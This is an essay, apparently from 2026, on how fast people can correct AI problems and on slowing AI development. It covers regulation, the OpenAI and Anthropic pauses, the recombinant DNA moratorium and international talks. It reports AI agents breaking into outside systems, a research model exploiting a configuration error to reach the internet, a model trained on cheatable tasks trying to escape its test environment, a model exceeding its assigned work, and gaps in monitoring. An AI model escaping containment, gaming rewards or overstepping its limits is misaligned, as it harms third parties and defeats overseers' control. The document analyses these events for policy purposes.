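These rules would shorten detection and decision, because the tests would take place before release and the government would already have the power to act on the results. The rules would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, some of whom may find the tests harder to afford, and Anthropic plans to spend substantial sums promoting its legislative proposal. But the government could use the same power to block Anthropic's models. In September, Amodei went further and called for the industry to slow down.

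Narayanan and Kapoor also want incident reporting, transparency from developers and more technical expertise in government, which they consider worthwhile whatever happens with AI. But they count licences for distributing powerful AI as a form of nonproliferation, and a government veto over releases would work much like such a licence. They argue that these restrictions leave society dependent on a few companies. If thousands of products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would rather have many developers, several regulators and strong defences where attackers strike.

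Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated tools for finding software flaws favour defenders, and that existing precautions against bioterrorism, such as controls on dangerous materials, will still work when terrorists use AI. Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology. If he is right, the risk of a biological attack is a better reason to block an AI release than the risk of hacking, because people can't protect themselves from a new virus as quickly as they can update software.

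But blocking an American model would delay the capability by only about four months if developers elsewhere kept publishing open weights at the current lag. Several of the leading open-weight developers, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, are Chinese. The main benefit of a veto would therefore be the delay, which is useful only if someone uses it to build the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

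### Using AI in government

If AI speeds up technology, it might speed up governments too. In a paper published by the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to forecast events better than the best human forecasters, predict the effects of proposed policies and check politicians' arguments for errors. AI tutors could keep ministers informed about unfamiliar subjects. AI negotiators could exchange secrets on behalf of two countries, report only the agreement they reached and delete the rest. This could allow some deals that neither side would risk proposing today.

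MacAskill and Moorhouse also list what would stay slow. People still have to read, think and persuade one another. Elections come at fixed intervals, and treaties can take years to negotiate. Officials working on sensitive matters often cannot use the strongest models because of procurement and privacy rules, and some will ignore good advice because they dislike it or don't trust its source. Governments could remove some of these obstacles now by changing the procurement rules and training staff.

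Even if AI could instantly do all the research, analysis and drafting for a new OSHA safety standard, the agency would still need at least a year to get permission to survey an industry and about eight months for a panel of small businesses. If one had to follow the other, these two steps alone would take 20 months, or five doublings at the current pace of AI. Only a change in the law could shorten these fixed steps.

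Opponents of a rule can use AI as well. American agencies have to consider the public's comments on a proposed rule, and software makes comments very easy to produce. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Agencies will need AI just to process the AI-written comments they receive.

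The greater danger is that officials approve decisions they cannot check. An official who gets five draft decisions a week can spend a day on each. If AI produces fifty, the official has 48 minutes for each, and the drafts may be more complicated than before. Reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied faced a similar increase and approved many more changes without comment. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) conclude from earlier studies that human reviewers tend to rubber-stamp when the pace is high and the output is opaque. They also promote their own framework, which depends on this conclusion, but the studies they cite come from several fields.

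Bernardi and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI systems produce work and audit records that people cannot follow, so institutions turn to AI auditors whose work is no easier to check. The response would then be fast, but nobody could tell whether it was correcting the right problem. One partial safeguard is to let AI draft freely while limiting how many important decisions an official can approve in a day. This gives up some speed, which may be acceptable for decisions that are hard to reverse but wasteful for the rest.

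### When oversight slows intervention

Adding rules and committees might make it harder to act in time. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) suggests that as AI becomes more complex and regulators demand more, organisations may look better governed while losing practical control of their AI systems. Frimpong presents this as an untested theory for others to investigate.

Frimpong describes four ways it could happen. First, authority may be scattered across departments. With an AI system that approves loans, for example, engineers run the software, lawyers handle liability, compliance staff interpret the rules and other managers act on the results, so a warning may have to pass through all of them. Second, companies may set up ethics committees that have no power to stop anything. Third, they may depend on outside suppliers whose models they cannot inspect or change. Fourth,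 the people in charge may become unable to act, which he calls "authority paralysis".

The Hugging Face intrusion partly fits this description, since the leaders who handled the break-in on OpenAI's server did not know what another team had seen weeks earlier. But few laws applied to OpenAI's internal tests, so heavy regulation is an unlikely cause, and any large organisation can lose track of who knows what. Civil aviation also counts against the hypothesis. It is among the most heavily regulated industries, yet regulators can ground an aircraft type within days of a crash.

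Researchers could test Frimpong's idea with drills, sending companies a fake alert before and after a new rule takes effect and timing how long each company takes to switch off the system concerned. If the rule added a committee and the shutdown took longer, that would be some evidence for the idea. A regulator could use the same drill to find the department where alerts get stuck.

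## Slowing the technology down

Some steps in the correction loop will stay slow however hard people try to hurry them, so people may need to slow the technology instead. In the earlier case, a problem doubles every four months, people have 16 months to correct it, and the response takes 20. If developers stopped all progress for six months, people would have 22 months and the response would succeed. But this works only if people keep working on the response during the pause, by detecting problems, understanding them or building safeguards. If they spend the pause designing the next model, the response also finishes six months later and still misses the deadline by four months.

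Slowing a technology down gains more time the earlier the slowdown starts. If the doubling time rises from four months to six, people gain twelve months when six doublings remain, but only four months when two remain. A six-month pause gains six months in both cases. A slowdown can therefore gain more time than a pause early on, but less near the end.

An early pause may also leave researchers with little to study. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have had this problem. AI models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so using them to study those risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to make extra research time worthwhile.

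### What exactly slows down

| Form | What stops | What can continue | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | Some or all training runs | Sales of existing models | OpenAI's two-week pause |
| Delay in release | Public use of a new model | Training, and use inside the company | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Limit on access | Use by most customers | Use by approved customers | Astra's advanced hacking abilities |
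| Sustained lower pace | Progress above a chosen rate | Training and release below that rate | Amodei's proposal |

These measures protect against different harms. A delay in release would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during testing. A pause in training does not stop criminals from using a model they already have access to.

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thinks that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give outsiders time to prepare defences, but it would also leave companies running ever more capable models internally, where few outsiders can examine them.

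Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes using tests for dangerous capabilities to decide when a pause starts and ends. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. They resume once they have studied the danger and put adequate precautions in place. The pauses could be voluntary at first and legally required later, but the scheme depends on tests that detect the danger.

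### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists have already tried a coordinated pause. In 1973 they developed a practical way to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. Some feared they might accidentally create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues, including two of the technique's inventors, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off only two kinds of genetic experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

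The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous microbes. The US government's 1976 guidelines built on this agreement.

Scientists learned very little about the danger during those seven months. They mostly worked out how to contain it, for example by using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which took another year or so to develop. A direct test came only in 1979, when American researchers working in a high-security laboratory reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The pause therefore led to safeguards that let people study the hazard.

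As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the moratorium. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on government grants that officials could withdraw. The field's leaders had proposed the pause themselves and described the forbidden experiments precisely. Hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet; Genentech, the first big company built on it, was founded in 1976.

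AI has some of the same advantages. Few companies can train a frontier model, and their data centres are hard to hide. But private investors pay for most of the work, so the threat of losing a grant has little effect, and a company that delays can lose customers as well as prestige. The dangerous experiments are also harder to identify in advance. Berg's group could list theirs in two sentences, while OpenAI did not realise that it should have stopped its routine test of hacking ability.

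### The pauses of 2026

The US government had slowed some AI releases by late July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon more than 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, takes the letter as proof that many of these employees expect such research to accelerate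 soon and are terrified of the consequences.

By then OpenAI had begun to pause parts of its work, and Anthropic soon did the same. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Company and start | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What changed before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after 20 July | The Hugging Face intrusion | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
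| OpenAI, by August | The same, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Stricter safety and security requirements for the run |
| Anthropic, about the end of July | Models' unauthorised actions in outside hacking tests | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks | Automatic blocking, and new rules for outside testers |
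| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Blocked internet access and repaired security flaws |

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests while its largest run was on hold (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring, which is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before this rule, the on-call staff had seen an alert and let the test run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

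Another failure soon followed the improvements. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and about three weeks later a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company contained the incident and then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

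OpenAI says in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. In October, METR and Redwood Research announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

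Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic's pause as the second by a leading AI company. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August, but some of the riskiest training tasks still needed to be checked by a person.

An earlier freeze at Anthropic is a better example of using time well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. Some tasks rewarded cheating and others were impossible to complete honestly. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10% of the tasks in use and returned them to use only after fixing them.

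To find out what such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations, which suggests that cleaning up the tasks was worth a month. Some problems still got through despite the freeze. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not shown how badly its models might behave in the outside hacking tests.

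OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and then gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. In one test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

Four weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described a similar problem with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it indefinitely because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned work. Good behaviour in one version had apparently not carried over to the next. This time the company acted before any customer had the model.

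OpenAI's two pauses in training add up to 25 days, about a fifth of the time capability takes to double if it doubles every four months. The pauses hardly lengthened the time left to act. They were useful because of the repairs, which the company could have made more easily before the incidents.

### Amodei's call for a lower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the agents at OpenAI behaved like a fanatical collective that could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He worries that within six to twelve months, such a group could take over computers across the whole internet. This is a guess, and he doesn't say how likely it is.

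He proposes three steps, which companies and governments can take in any order. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting the evaluators in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

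Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use it for alignment research. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for interpretability, longer testing and more careful operations. A few two-week pauses would gain much less than a year. If the critical level is six doublings away at four months each, developers would have to stretch the doubling time to six months to gain a year. If it is only three doublings away, they would have to stretch it to eight months, which means halving the pace.

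*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The law would also require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators had already started work at Anthropic by then. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

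Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is not convinced that a company can lead the race and also make it safer. Anthropic hopes that competitors will copy its safety practices, but they also copy its speed. Zvi considers even the best of these practices woefully inadequate, so in his view the race gets faster and safety improves too little to make up for it. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field, but thinks its influence on other companies justifies this.

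### What governments have agreed to

Amodei's plan needs governments, and the US government has refused to slow AI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and sets no limit on the pace of development. If a later government set such a limit, however, outside auditors could check that companies comply.

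The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. It had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei calls for cooperation with China but also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should accept a slower pace that is meant to keep them behind.

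The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The reporting channel could help each side learn about an accident sooner, but it doesn't commit either side to slowing down.

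The Cold War gives some reason for hope. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. Each side could detect explosions in the air from far away, but the treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Satellites can show a government a large data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An agreement on the pace of AI development would therefore need inspectors or a technical way to verify what the chips are doing, which is the kind of tool the employees' letter asked for.

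### If rivals continue

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. If the leading company pauses while the others continue, it delays the most capable models by at most the length of its lead. For example, a company that is four months ahead and pauses for a year delays those models by four months and ends the year eight months behind.

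This objection is strong against a unilateral pause meant to give society more time, but much weaker when the company's own system is the problem. OpenAI's agents were breaking into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI could stop them whatever Anthropic or a Chinese laboratory did. Anthropic similarly distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed, from pacing across the industry, which requires coordination that others can verify.

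Companies would have trouble agreeing on a pace even if they all wanted to. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Since laws take time, he wants companies to begin with voluntary standards. An agreement among the leading American companies would have some effect without China, but only until developers elsewhere caught up.

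### Stored-up computing power

A pause might also lead to a sudden jump later. Suppose governments ban large training runs for a year, while companies keep buying chips and improving their algorithms. At the growth rates MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, the first run after the ban could use the equivalent of more than ten times as much computing power as the last run before it, so a year's progress might arrive in one release. People would have gained some time but lost the chance to learn from intermediate versions.

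In practice the jump would probably be smaller. Chips lose value as they age, and investors would buy fewer of them if nobody could use them for new models. Developers also learn how to do each training run from the one before, so a year without large runs would leave them with untested ideas. Governments could reduce the danger further by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs when a ban ends. The same applies to a sustained speed limit, because unused computing power builds up under that too.

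Restricting one model can free computing power for others. From 7 August, OpenAI allowed Astra to run only in its most secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. This offset about 85% of the decline. By my arithmetic, the total fell by only about 2%.

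A company can therefore do almost as much research as before under a limit on one model. The limit may still be useful, since work on less capable models is presumably less dangerous and some of it may improve safety. But researchers could also use the time to develop methods that make the restricted model advance faster once the limit ends. Anyone who wants to slow progress as a whole has to specify what companies may do with the spare chips. OpenAI took a first step by giving safety research priority in moving to the secure environments.

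### What people lose by waiting

Delay also harms people. Amodei, who hopes AI will help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, mentions that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Nick Bostrom takes this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die anyway. If a safe superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, people would live for about 1,400 years on average, compared with roughly 40 more years now. Developing superintelligence would then raise average life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone.

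It can still make sense to wait while safety improves. Around 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If we count only survival into the age of safe superintelligence, another year of waiting is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20% to 15%, but not if it cut the risk from 2% to 1.8%.

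Bostrom's more detailed models include the quality of people's lives and how much they value the distant future. Under many assumptions, he finds that the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. A month of delay should reduce the risk most at that point, because researchers can work on the actual system. He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

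The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive. If future generations count too, extinction is a vastly greater loss and a few years' delay matters much less. He argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, on this view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His 1,400-year figure also assumes that superintelligence would largely defeat ageing, which is uncertain.

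The pauses of 2026 did little harm by either standard. Doctors and scientists could keep using the models they already had, and the companies lost only weeks. A slowdown of one or two years would be a more serious sacrifice, and its supporters have to show that the extra research would reduce the risk enough to justify the delay.

### Who controls the restricted technology

Restrictions can also give a few companies and governments too much power. When OpenAI limits Astra's advanced hacking abilities to chosen testers, the company decides which defenders get the best tools. If it also delays releases while continuing to train, it widens the gap between what its staff can use and what everyone else can. Pausing training does not widen that gap, so people who worry mainly about concentrated power have reason to prefer a pause to a delayed release.

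A limit on the whole industry might protect the companies already in front. Amodei argues that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is more attractive to Anthropic than to a company trying to catch up. Lawmakers in California and New York tried to spare smaller companies by applying most duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. But startups dispute that such exemptions free them from the burden, according to Lawfare. For example, a large customer may demand the same safety paperwork from every supplier.

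Embedded evaluators could prevent some abuses by checking that a company applies the limits to its own staff as well as its customers. They would need the right to publish what they find, and someone other than the company would have to choose and pay them. Otherwise the company could replace them when it disliked their findings.
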